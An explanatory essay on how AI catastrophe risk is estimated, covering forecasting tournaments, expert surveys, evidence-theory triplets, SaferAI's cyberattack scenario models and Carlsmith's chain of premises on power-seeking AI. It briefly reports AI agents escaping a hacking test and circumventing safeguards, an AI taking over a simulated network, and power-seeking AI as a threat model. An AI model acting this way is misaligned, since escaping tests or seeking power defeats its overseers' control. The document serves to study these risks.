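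The Forecasting Research Institute then brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. Its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* summarises the study, and *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) is the full report. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, gives the estimates of an existential catastrophe from AI as 0.1% for the sceptical group and 25% for the concerned group. The concerned participants gave weight to the fact that more intelligent species have driven less intelligent ones extinct, and they were more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with many steps. The sceptics distrusted such arguments and thought that sweeping changes tend to be slow. If people disagree about how far to trust a long argument, new facts about AI models may do little to reduce their disagreement.

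For the MIT survey, Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds. The panel gave its first answers in September 2025. In October and November, the experts saw the spread of everyone's answers and the written reasons for them, and could revise their own. Each expert rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so the number of raters varied from 34 to 163 per risk. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic.

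| Panel | Event | Deadline | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament, 88 superforecasters | AI reduces humanity to fewer than 5,000 people | 2100 | 0.38% (median) |
| Tournament, 29 AI experts | The same | 2100 | 3% (median) |
| Tournament, 88 superforecasters | AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | 2.13% (median) |
| Tournament, 30 AI experts | The same | 2100 | 12% (median) |
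| Sceptical group | Existential catastrophe from AI | 2100 | 0.1% |
| Concerned group | The same | 2100 | 25% |
| MIT survey | Catastrophic harm from AI's dangerous capabilities, such as more than 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses | 2030 | 21.5% (mean) |

The MIT survey has by far the nearest deadline and almost the highest probability. For 2030, the tournament's AI experts gave a median probability of 0.35% for a catastrophe, and its superforecasters gave 0.01%.

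### What moves the answer

Definitions account for part of the gap between 0.35% and 21.5%. Ten per cent of humanity is about 800 million people, 800 times the MIT survey's threshold of a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues raised their financial threshold for a catastrophe from the $10 billion used in pilot tests to $100 billion, because some of the risks on their list already cost more than $10 billion a year. With the lower threshold, experts on those risks would have been estimating the probability of something that was already happening.

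The format of a question can matter more than the definition. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal cites a test that the Forecasting Research Institute ran on college graduates. When the Institute asked for percentages, their median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%. In a follow-up, it first gave them examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower. The post attributes this to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number that comes to mind. Neither format is neutral, because the lightning example leads people to think of tiny numbers and a request for a percentage leads them to think of numbers between 1 and 100. At least one of the two medians must be wrong by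 orders of magnitude, though experts' answers may depend less on the format than the public's do.

The MIT format may have had a similar effect. Someone with no idea how bad a risk is might put 20 of their 100 points on each of the five levels. The panel's averages for "catastrophic" were close to that for the two highest-rated risks, at 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. Other risks got less, such as 12.8% for false information, so the experts were not simply spreading their points evenly. But entering 10 points for "catastrophic" takes much less thought than entering 0.01.

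Panels also differ in who joins them. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (2026) compares an audience with AI researchers surveyed in 2023. Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. The audience's median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%, while the researchers' median was 5%. The questions were worded slightly differently and asked more than two years apart, but people who choose to spend an evening on AI risk are also likely to be worried about it. Saeri and colleagues suspect something similar of experts who nominate themselves for a survey. Of the 826 experts they invited from their own database or on a colleague's recommendation, only 163 completed the survey.

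The organisers then have to choose an average. For the 1,321 researchers who answered the 2023 question, the median was 5% but the mean was 16.2%. A few high answers can pull the mean well above the median. Suppose seven people answer 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 30% and 70%. The median is the middle answer, 5%. The mean is 16.7%, and the 70% answer contributes 10 points of it. Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean of the odds, which here gives 4.2%, but it is sensitive to very low answers. If the lowest answer is 0.0001% instead of 0.1%, the median stays at 5% and the mean barely moves, but the geometric mean falls to 1.6%.

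An analyst who wants to know what a typical expert thinks should use the median. For calculating expected deaths, the mean makes more sense if every panel member is equally likely to be right, because a one-in-seven chance that the risk is 70% matters a great deal. The tournament reports medians and the MIT survey reports means, so their figures could differ even if the two panels gave identical sets of answers.

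Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the MIT results into an overall chance of catastrophe. If 18 risks each had an independent 10% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. But they did not ask for the joint probability, and the risks are probably correlated, since a war or a rapid jump in AI capabilities could set off several at once. The categories also overlap, so an AI model that helps someone make a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

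### What the track record covers

Some of the tournament's short-range questions have now resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved when it was written. Both superforecasters and experts had badly underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when one did. Across that question and three on AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. All four results came from the same wave of progress in language models, so they are closer to one surprise than to four.

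Superforecasters and experts both overestimated progress in climate technology, such as cheap hydrogen made with renewable electricity. Over all the resolved questions, the superforecasters were about as accurate as the experts were on questions in their own fields. Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, which were to predict no change and to predict that the current trend would continue. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably, which is a good reason to ask a panel instead of a single expert.

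The underestimate of AI progress explains only part of the disagreement about extinction risk. In a survey after the tournament, participants re-estimated that risk assuming that artificial general intelligence, meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or something equally transformative, arrives by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. So even if the superforecasters had accepted much faster progress, their estimates would have stayed well below the experts'. Most of the disagreement was about what happens after such an AI exists, and benchmark results provide little evidence about that.

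The Institute also compared people's accuracy on the short-range questions with their views of the long-range risks, and the correlations were all close to zero. So an official cannot look up the most accurate forecasters and adopt their figure for extinction.

Waiting will not help much either. As Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* points out, humanity's survival to 2100 would hardly show whether 3% or 0.4% was the better forecast. Someone who first thought the two equally likely to be correct would then give the 3% forecast a 49.3% chance of being right. Even if the choice were between the concerned group's 25% and the sceptics' 0.1%, the chance that 25% was correct would fall only from 50% to about 43%. Before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that existential risk is poorly suited to forecasting contests,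 because feedback comes slowly and good short-term substitutes for the long-term outcome are hard to find.

### Are the numbers too unreliable for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, think governments should not rely on these probabilities at all, though they don't object to forecasting extinction as an academic exercise. In their view, a democratic government should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A forecaster who wants a government to act on a probability must therefore be able to justify it, and they argue that every known way of justifying one fails for AI.

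People usually justify a risk estimate by past experience. An insurer estimates one driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, who form the reference class. People have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes for extinction by AI. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

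A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. No human has seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. They can also calculate roughly how big an impact would darken the sky and ruin agriculture. With AI, the unknowns are technological progress and how people govern it, and there is no comparable theory of either.

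The remaining evidence is the forecaster's own record, but a forecaster could overstate the probability of a rare disaster ten-thousandfold and still have an excellent record. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never goes below 1%, even for an event with a one-in-a-million chance. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two differ on only one question in a hundred, and then only slightly. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that showing the first forecaster is better would take on the order of 100 million forecasts under one standard scoring rule and a trillion under another.

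This result depends on mixing a few rare events into many ordinary ones. Organisers could instead collect 300 independent events to which the cautious forecaster gave a 1% chance. If none of them happened, that would be decent evidence that the forecaster exaggerates risks, just as 300 clean test runs are evidence against a failure rate of 1%. So the number of questions is a smaller obstacle than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. But organisers would have to use events such as dam failures and epidemics, and then assume that someone who forecasts those well also forecasts AI extinction well. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection about reference classes applies to that assumption too.

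They also give reasons to expect forecasts to exaggerate the risk. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and the forecasting community overlaps with groups that already worry about extinction. They leave out reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict AI.

A common reply to people who refuse to estimate a risk is that their decisions still imply an estimate. Suppose a safety measure costs $10 billion and would halve the chance of a disaster that would do $10 trillion of damage. Judged by money alone, the measure is worth its cost if the chance of disaster is above 0.2%, because halving a 0.2% chance prevents $10 billion of expected damage. A government that rejects the measure because the risk is too speculative has acted as if the chance were below 0.2%, without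 having to defend that figure. The reply works against a government that says it won't act because it can't know the risk. It is weaker against one that gives other reasons, such as doubt that the measure would halve the risk or a belief that people have a right to publish software.

If forecasts of AI risk are unreliable, they can't justify assuming the risk is low any more than assuming it is high, as a reader pointed out in a comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. The reader asked why policies shouldn't also have to do more good than harm if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. That is a claim about the probability of extinction, and it is no easier to justify from past cases or theory than the forecasts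 they reject.

The replies also have a weakness. If an official gives equal weight to estimates of one in a million and 10%, the average is about 5%, and the lower estimate has almost no effect on it. Anyone could then change policy by giving a higher estimate, and the lightning experiment shows how easily a question can produce high estimates.

Narayanan and Kapoor make a strong case against using 0.38% or 25% in a cost-benefit calculation as if it were a measurement, but they do not show that a government may treat the risk as zero. It is often more useful to work out the probability at which a measure becomes worthwhile and compare the panels' estimates with that threshold. In the example, the threshold is 0.2%. The sceptical group's estimate of 0.1% is below it and the concerned group's 25% is far above it, so the two groups would disagree about the measure. If the measure cost only $500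 million, the threshold would be 0.01% and both groups should support it.

The tournament's participants came close to this kind of agreement. Hadshar reports that superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share when the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among different risks. After the tournament, they agreed less about how to divide $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on these risks, and the superforecasters put nuclear weapons ahead of AI.

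### Belief, probability and plausibility

One problem is that a single probability can't express "I don't know". titotal imagines asking a friend for the chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano has a huge, crater-forming eruption in the next 50 years. The friend knows little about volcanoes and doesn't want to sound overconfident, so he says 5%, which states a high risk when he meant only that he didn't know. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000.

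Lohn, a researcher at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes recording ignorance separately. He borrows his method from evidence theory, a branch of mathematics that Glenn Shafer set out in a 1976 book, and explains it with a die. Someone has seen three of its six sides, one with a star and two blank. The other three could have anything on them.

The person can now answer three different questions about the next roll:

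- How strong is the evidence that a star will come up? Only one side in six certainly has a star, so the answer is 1/6. Lohn calls this belief.
- How likely is a star? One of the three visible sides has one, so a reasonable estimate is 1/3. This is the probability.
- How far does the evidence leave a star possible? Only the two blank sides rule it out, so the answer is 4/6. Lohn calls this plausibility.

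The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 comes from the three hidden sides. If the person looked at those sides, belief, probability and plausibility would all be equal.

For a catastrophe, Lohn writes an expert's view as a confidence triplet [C, N, I]. C is the expert's certainty that the catastrophe will happen, N is the certainty that it will not, and I is ignorance. The three add up to 1, and the other quantities follow from them:

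belief = C

plausibility = C + I = 1 − N

probability = C / (C + N)

The triplet for the die is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6], which gives 1/6, 4/6 and 1/3 as before.

Two experts can report the same probability but claim to know very different amounts. The triplets [0.25, 0.75, 0] and [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] both give a probability of 0.25. The first expert claims to know everything relevant and thinks the evidence is three to one against a catastrophe, so belief and plausibility are both 0.25. The second expert has almost no evidence either way, so belief is 0.001 and plausibility is 0.997. More research should hardly change the first expert's probability, but it could move the second's almost anywhere.

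The two probabilities are equal only because Lohn's formula divides the unknown part in the same ratio as the known part, as though the hidden sides of the die resembled the visible ones. Another convention splits the unknown part equally between catastrophe and no catastrophe, which leaves the first expert's probability at 0.25 but raises the second's to 0.499. A tiny amount of evidence can't justify either convention, which is a good reason to report the whole triplet.

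Lohn uses triplets to re-examine the sceptical and concerned groups. The triplet [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] would give the sceptics' 0.1%, and [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] would give the concerned group's 25%. Both groups would then see equally little evidence for a catastrophe and would disagree only about the evidence against one. Lohn doesn't think this is what they meant. Judging by the reasons they gave, the concerned group probably had a higher C and the sceptics a higher N. But nobody asked them, so we can't tell how much of their 250-fold disagreement was about the evidence rather than about how to treat a lack of it.

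### Combining experts who disagree

Evidence theory also has rules for combining experts. Suppose expert A has some evidence for a catastrophe and none against, [0.2, 0, 0.8], while expert B has only evidence against, [0, 0.6, 0.4]. Dempster's rule, the oldest of these methods, multiplies each part of A's triplet by each part of B's. Four of the products are not zero:

- A's evidence for a catastrophe with B's ignorance: 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, which counts for a catastrophe.
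- A's ignorance with B's evidence against: 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, which counts against.
- A's ignorance with B's ignorance: 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, which stays ignorance.
- A's evidence for with B's evidence against: 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. Both cannot be right, so this is conflict.

Dempster's rule discards the conflict and divides the other three numbers by the remaining 1 − 0.12 = 0.88, so that they add up to 1 again. The result is about [0.09, 0.55, 0.36], which gives a belief of 0.09 and a plausibility of 0.45.

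In his appendix, Lohn works through Dempster's rule and Yager's rule, which counts conflict as ignorance instead. He also gives a third method, logarithmic pooling, for experts who have interpreted the same evidence differently. It multiplies the square roots of the experts' matching entries and rescales the results. The table applies all three methods and a plain average to A and B.

| Method | Combined triplet | Belief | Plausibility |
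|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster's rule | [0.09, 0.55, 0.36] | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| Yager's rule | [0.08, 0.48, 0.44] | 0.08 | 0.52 |
| Logarithmic pooling | [0, 0, 1] | 0 | 1 |
| Plain average | [0.1, 0.3, 0.6] | 0.1 | 0.7 |

Logarithmic pooling multiplies the experts' probabilities together. A gave zero to "no catastrophe" and B gave zero to "catastrophe", so both products are zero and the method erases all the evidence either of them had. An analyst who plans to use it should not let experts enter exact zeros.

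Dempster's and Yager's rules nearly agree because A and B conflict so little. When experts conflict sharply, discarding the conflict can produce absurd results. Lotfi Zadeh, whom Lohn cites, gave the best-known example. One doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and allows 1% for a brain tumour. Another is 99% sure of concussion and also allows 1% for a tumour. The tumour is the only diagnosis that both consider possible, so Dempster's rule discards everything else and assigns the tumour 100%, although both doctors thought it very unlikely.

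The same thing can happen with AI risk. If one expert says [0.99, 0.01, 0] and another says [0.01, 0.99, 0], Dempster's rule gives [0.5, 0.5, 0]. This means an even chance of catastrophe and no ignorance, even though the experts contradict each other. Yager's rule gives about [0.01, 0.01, 0.98], which describes much better what an outsider has learned from them.

Defenders of Dempster's rule can answer that the inputs are at fault, because each doctor gave the other's main diagnosis no chance and nobody should be that sure. An analyst can correct for overconfidence by treating each expert as only partly reliable and moving the rest of their certainty to ignorance. If each doctor is 90% reliable, Dempster's rule gives a belief of about 1% in a tumour. Yager's rule also has a drawback, because its result depends on the order in which experts are combined. If a third expert gives the same triplet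 as A, the combined belief is 0.17 when A and B are combined first, but 0.14 when the two who agree are combined first.

A more common mistake would be to use Dempster's or Yager's rule on experts who are not independent. Suppose ten experts each say [0.15, 0, 0.85]. Both rules treat these as ten separate pieces of evidence and give a belief of 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 0.80. If all ten got their 0.15 from the same well-known paper, the belief should still be 0.15. The members of a Delphi panel read one another's reasons between rounds, so both rules are a poor fit for the MIT survey. Lohn would use logarithmic pooling for experts like these.

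Lohn doesn't claim that his numbers would be more accurate than probabilities. Experts would still be guessing, and they have had less practice at this kind of guess. He wants anyone who asks an expert for the probability of a catastrophe to also ask how strong the evidence for it is, and how strong the evidence against it is. He knew of no study that had tried this for AI risk.

He also expects that high plausibilities may push governments towards more aggressive action. This calls for some caution, because a danger that nobody has studied has a plausibility of 1, however far-fetched it is, since there is no evidence against it. The $10 billion measure pays for itself if the risk is above 0.2%. For the expert with [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], belief is below that threshold and plausibility is far above it, so the evidence doesn't show whether the measure is worth buying, and it may be better to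 pay for research first. The expert with [0.25, 0.75, 0] finds a catastrophe much less plausible but should want the measure at once.

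## Building a scenario model and putting numbers in it

An expert who gives one probability for a whole catastrophe has to combine many smaller judgements in their head, so nobody else can see which of those judgements caused a disagreement. A scenario model keeps the judgements separate by mapping the steps from a hazard to a harm and putting a probability or a rate on each step. An analyst can then calculate the total risk and see how much it changes when one step changes.

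### Fault trees and event trees

The technique comes from nuclear engineering. According to Jackson and colleagues, the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the chance of catastrophic failure in a complex machine. Its analysts broke a disaster into smaller events, such as a component failing, whose probabilities they could estimate.

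An event tree starts from a trigger and works forward. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of reactor operation. The emergency cooling then works or fails, and if it fails, the containment building holds or leaks. If the cooling fails one time in 100 and the containment one time in 10, the branch that ends in a large release happens 1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/10 times per year of operation, or once in a million years.

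A fault tree starts from a failure and works back to its causes, so it could supply the "one time in 100" for the cooling. Suppose the cooling fails if both of its pumps fail, or if the power supply they share fails. If each pump independently fails 5% of the time, both fail 0.25% of the time. If the power supply fails 0.75% of the time, the total is about 1%. The power supply accounts for three-quarters of that total, so adding a third pump could reduce it by at most a quarter. An engineer who forgot about the power supply would estimate the failure rate at a quarter of its true value.

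These calculations work because engineers can divide a reactor into parts, have failure records for those parts, and can expect the reactor to behave next year much as it did this year. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, explain why general-purpose AI is different. An analyst can divide a power grid into generators, transformers and breakers and combine their failure rates, but nobody can yet divide a neural network into parts like these. An AI system's behaviour can also change whenever its developer retrains it. And unlike a reactor part, it may look for ways around its safeguards and fail in ways its designers never considered, as OpenAI's agents did when they got out of their hacking test.

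An analyst can draw a tree of the events around an AI system. For example, criminals have to get into a company's network before they can encrypt its files, whether or not AI helps them.

### SaferAI's method

In December 2025 the research organisation SaferAI published a six-step method for building such models. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to cyberattacks.

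**Choosing scenarios.** Each scenario combines an attacker, a target and a method of attack. Attackers range from hobbyists to the most capable states. The categories in the methodology paper allow 560 combinations. The team cut these to nine by favouring attacks that have been common and dropping unrealistic ones, near-duplicates and those in which it expected AI to make almost no difference. The nine include phishing by amateurs, ransomware against small and large companies, sabotage of infrastructure, and espionage by states. This selection gives less weight to new kinds of attack, such as one that an AI agent carries out on its own initiative.

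**Breaking them into steps.** Four factors multiply to give the expected damage per year:

number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

The team splits the chance of success further with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts hackers' actions into 14 tactics, such as gaining initial access. If an attack needs three steps with chances of 50%, 40% and 30%, it succeeds 6% of the time. If the attacker can try two independent ways to do the first step, each with a 50% chance, that step succeeds 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 75% of the time and the attack 9% of the time. Experts find narrow steps easier to estimate, but a model built from them can leave out routes that an overall judgement would cover.

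**Setting a baseline without AI.** The team estimated each factor from crime statistics, security companies' reports and case studies, mostly from years when AI was little help to hackers. A specialist reviewed each baseline. To test the process, the team gave one reviewer twelve probabilities, three of which had false values and explanations. The reviewer objected to all three. That is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer, and spotting planted errors doesn't show that the other nine values were right.

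**Choosing tests.** The scenario models use scores on two tests of AI hacking skill. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws. Some of the scenarios begin with a deceptive email, but neither test measures how well an AI model can deceive people, so estimates for those steps have to be extrapolated from hacking puzzles.

**Linking scores to steps.** For each step, experts answer a question of the form "if this is the hardest task an AI model can solve, how likely is a criminal group with full access to it to succeed here?" The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. They covered only one scenario, ransomware against small companies, which required about 50 estimates from each expert over two rounds. For the other eight scenarios, the team had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five security specialists. On the ransomware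 scenario, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower than the experts', by up to 70%.

**Simulating and reporting a range.** The team turns each expert's best guess and range for each factor into a probability distribution. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer picks an expert at random, draws one value for every factor from that expert's distributions, calculates the expected annual damage and repeats the process many times. Drawing all the values from one expert at a time avoids mixing a pessimist's answers with an optimist's. The simulation produces a range of values for the expected annual damage, so an analyst can say, for instance, that there is a 90% chance it exceeds $1 billion. The range reflects the experts' uncertainty about the average year, and the damage in real years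 would also vary around that average.

### What the cyber models found

In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated damage was higher with the AI of October 2025 than without AI, and higher still with a hypothetical model that could solve every task in both tests. But the team had already excluded scenarios where it expected AI to make no difference, so the seven-in-nine share is weak evidence about cyberattacks in general.

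Phishing by amateurs increased most with 2025 AI. In some scenarios, AI mainly brought in more attackers, while in others it mainly made attacks more likely to succeed or more damaging. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor to the increase. AI did not consistently help beginners more than experts, or the reverse.

In the two remaining scenarios, espionage by states and ransomware against large companies, the estimated damage fell. The simulated experts reasoned that the AI tools of the time would get in the way of skilled attackers. Murray and colleagues also point to a statistical cause, which is that the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had. For quantities, the models calculate the mean as

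(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

If the baseline damage is most likely $2 million but could be anything from $1 million to $30 million, the mean is $6.5 million. If an estimator keeps the most likely value at $2 million but narrows the range to between $1 million and $4 million, the mean drops to about $2.2 million. Expected damage falls by two-thirds, even though the estimate for a typical attack hasn't changed.

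The human experts expected AI to increase the damage from ransomware attacks on small companies much more than the simulated experts did, in some cases by more than ten times as much. Their estimates were also so skewed that fewer than a quarter of the scenario model's draws were as high as the mean. If the simulated experts were similarly cautious in the other eight scenarios, the totals for those scenarios are too low, but nobody has checked them against a human panel.

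Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The scenario models assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI and that defenders don't respond, which makes the totals too high. The scenario models also leave out new kinds of attack, which makes the totals too low. The AI they describe also predates the UK AI Security Institute's report of an AI model taking over a 32-step simulated network. The method needs tests that the best AI models cannot yet complete, so SaferAI will have to find new tests and repeat the elicitation as AI models improve.

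### Bayesian networks and bands

SaferAI stores its scenarios as Bayesian networks, in which each node is an uncertain quantity and arrows show which nodes influence which. Each node has a table of its probabilities for each state of the nodes that influence it. SaferAI mostly uses the network to multiply values along a chain of nodes. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes using such networks to monitor how close AI is to an intolerable level of risk, and to update the estimate as evidence arrives.

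Suppose analysts think there is a 30% chance that a new AI model can write expert-level malware. An attack that uses it succeeds 2% of the time if it can and 0.5% of the time if it can't, so the overall chance is 0.95%. A red team then gets the model to produce working malware in a test that capable models pass 80% of the time and other models 10% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the model is capable rises from 30% to

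(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 77%

and the chance that an attack succeeds rises to about 1.7%. The network also works backwards. If, before any test, the analysts had learned only that an attack had succeeded, the chance that the model was capable would have risen from 30% to 63%. SaferAI's simplified networks cannot answer every question of this kind, such as how likely an attacker who succeeded at one step was to succeed at another.

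Networks can also combine opinion with data. If an expert estimates a 20% chance of success and the analysts give that opinion the weight of ten observations, it counts as two successes in ten. If a trial then produces five successes in ten, the combined estimate is seven in twenty, or 35%. The analysts must decide how many observations an opinion is worth, and in a field with little data that choice can determine the answer.

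The tables grow quickly. A node that depends on ten others, each with two states, needs a probability for each of 1,024 combinations. The arrows also cannot form a loop, so a standard network cannot directly represent attackers and defenders who keep responding to each other.

Wisakanto and colleagues prefer bands that each cover an order of magnitude or so, because they doubt that anyone can justify a precise probability for an event without precedent. Their assessors go through an AI system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge and what it has access to, and trace how each could lead to harm, rather than starting from a few well-known attacks. They also work back from possible harms to the features of the system that would allow them. Murray and colleagues summarise the likelihood of a harmful scenario as the chance that a capability exists, times the chance that someone misuses it if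 it exists, times the chance that the misuse leads to harm. The likelihood and severity bands together place the scenario on one of ten risk levels.

This method is better for finding neglected hazards than starting from nine familiar attacks, and its wide bands reflect how little anyone knows. But it measures policy changes poorly. If a band runs from 1% to 10%, a risk that falls by three-quarters, from 8% to 2%, stays in the same band.

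### A misuse example

Suppose 20 groups worldwide could attempt a biological attack, each has a 10% chance of attempting one in a given year, and each attempt has a 1% chance of success. The expected number of successful attacks is 20 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.02 a year, or one every 50 years. Over ten years, the chance of at least one is about 18%.

Now suppose AI raises the number of capable groups to 30 and the chance of success to 2%. The rate becomes 30 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.06 a year, and the ten-year chance rises to about 45%. To see which change matters more, an analyst can make them one at a time. The rate is 0.03 with only the extra groups and 0.04 with only the higher chance of success, so the higher chance of success matters more here. Together the changes add 0.04 to the rate, more than the 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.03 they add separately, because the new groups also have the higher chance of success.

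SaferAI divides such joint effects using Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing credit among contributors. In a model that only multiplies, each factor's share is the logarithm of its increase divided by the logarithm of the total increase. The number of groups rose by a factor of 1.5 and the chance of success by a factor of 2, for a total factor of 3. The number of groups therefore accounts for log 1.5 / log 3 = 37% of the effect, and the chance of success for 63%.

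The analyst also needs to know which input makes the answer most uncertain. Doubling any of the three inputs doubles the total, so the one with the widest plausible range adds the most uncertainty. The table uses the case without AI again and varies one input at a time across an invented range, with the other two held at their central values.

| Input | Central value | Plausible range | Successful attacks per year |
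|---|---|---|---|
| Capable groups | 20 | 10 to 40 | 0.01 to 0.04 |
| Chance that a group attempts an attack in a year | 10% | 5% to 20% | 0.01 to 0.04 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 1% | 0.1% to 10% | 0.002 to 0.2 |

This is a sensitivity analysis. The chance of success matters most, because varying it across its range changes the total by a factor of 100, while varying any other input changes it by a factor of 4. Better evidence about what stops attacks from succeeding would therefore narrow the estimate much more than better intelligence about the number of groups. This conclusion depends on the ranges, however, and if nobody knew whether there were 2 capable groups or 200, the number of groups would matter just as much as the chance of success.

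Changing one input at a time can also miss connections between inputs. If attacks become twice as likely to succeed, more groups may decide that an attack is worth attempting. If the yearly chance of an attempt rises from 10% to 15% as a result, the rate with AI is 0.09 instead of 0.06. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their models leave out this kind of connection.

Also, not every successful attack is a catastrophe. If one success in 50 kills more than a million people, the rate of catastrophes that large is 0.0012 a year with AI. The "one in 50" may be harder to estimate than anything in the table. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling such extreme outcomes separately, because experts find it hard to account for them when estimating an average.

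### A chain of premises for loss of control

Loss of control has no baseline without AI and no record of past attempts to count. The best-known estimate is a chain of conditional probabilities. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considered AI systems that are highly capable, make and carry out plans, and understand the world well enough to see how power would help them. He split the risk that such systems cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 into six premises.

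| Premise | Probability if the premises above it hold |
|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
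| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to above 10%. The product doubles if the first five probabilities rise modestly, to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46%.

Splitting the argument into a chain of premises makes it easier to see which ones new evidence affects. The breach of Hugging Face is some evidence that developers struggle to build capable systems that stay within their instructions, but it hardly affects the premise that nearly all of humanity permanently loses power. Someone who agrees with Carlsmith on every other premise but gives this one 1% instead of 40% gets an overall probability of about 0.1%.

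*Dissolving AI Risk* (Froolow, 2022) kept Carlsmith's chain but replaced his single probabilities with the spread of answers from a survey. A computer drew an answer for each premise, multiplied them and repeated this many times. The headline result was 1.6%, which is lower partly because it is a geometric mean of the odds instead of an ordinary mean.

### How multiplication misleads

Using the mean instead of the median can more than double an estimate, as an invented six-step chain shows. Suppose that at each step half the experts say 30% and half say 90%. The average answer is 60% at every step, and multiplying the averages gives 0.6⁶, or 4.7%. If a computer instead picks one of the two answers at random for each step and multiplies them, the median result has three high answers and three low ones and comes to 2.0%. The mean of all the draws is still 4.7%, and 83% of it comes from the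 roughly one-third of draws with at least four high answers. As with a panel's answers, 4.7% is the figure to use for expected deaths, and 2.0% describes a typical draw.

Random draws also assume the steps are unrelated. But an expert who says 90% at one step may say 90% at the others, and the steps may share a cause, like the two pumps with one power supply. If the answers are always all high or all low, half the draws give 0.9⁶, or 53%, and the other half give nearly zero. The mean is then 27%, almost six times the mean for unrelated steps, although the average answer at each step is still 60%.

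Ignoring correlation can also make a total too high. Suppose an attacker has five ways into a network, each with a 10% chance of working. If they are independent, the chance that at least one works is 41%. If all five depend on the same unpatched flaw, the chance could be as low as 10%. In a chain, one step can also make the next less likely. After a disaster that does $1 trillion of damage, governments might shut down the systems responsible before those systems gain more power. Carlsmith's conditional probabilities are meant to take this into account, but estimating them requires imagining how people would behave after such a disaster.

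The way an analyst divides up the scenario also affects the estimate. Ten necessary steps at 90% each multiply to 35%. If the right figure for each was 99%, the answer should have been 90%, so slightly low figures at every step make the total much too low. Leaving out routes to catastrophe also lowers the total. Carlsmith's 5%, for example, covers catastrophes from power-seeking AI but not from deliberate misuse by people. An attack model that leaves out defences, such as the developer's filters and the victim's security team, will overstate the danger.

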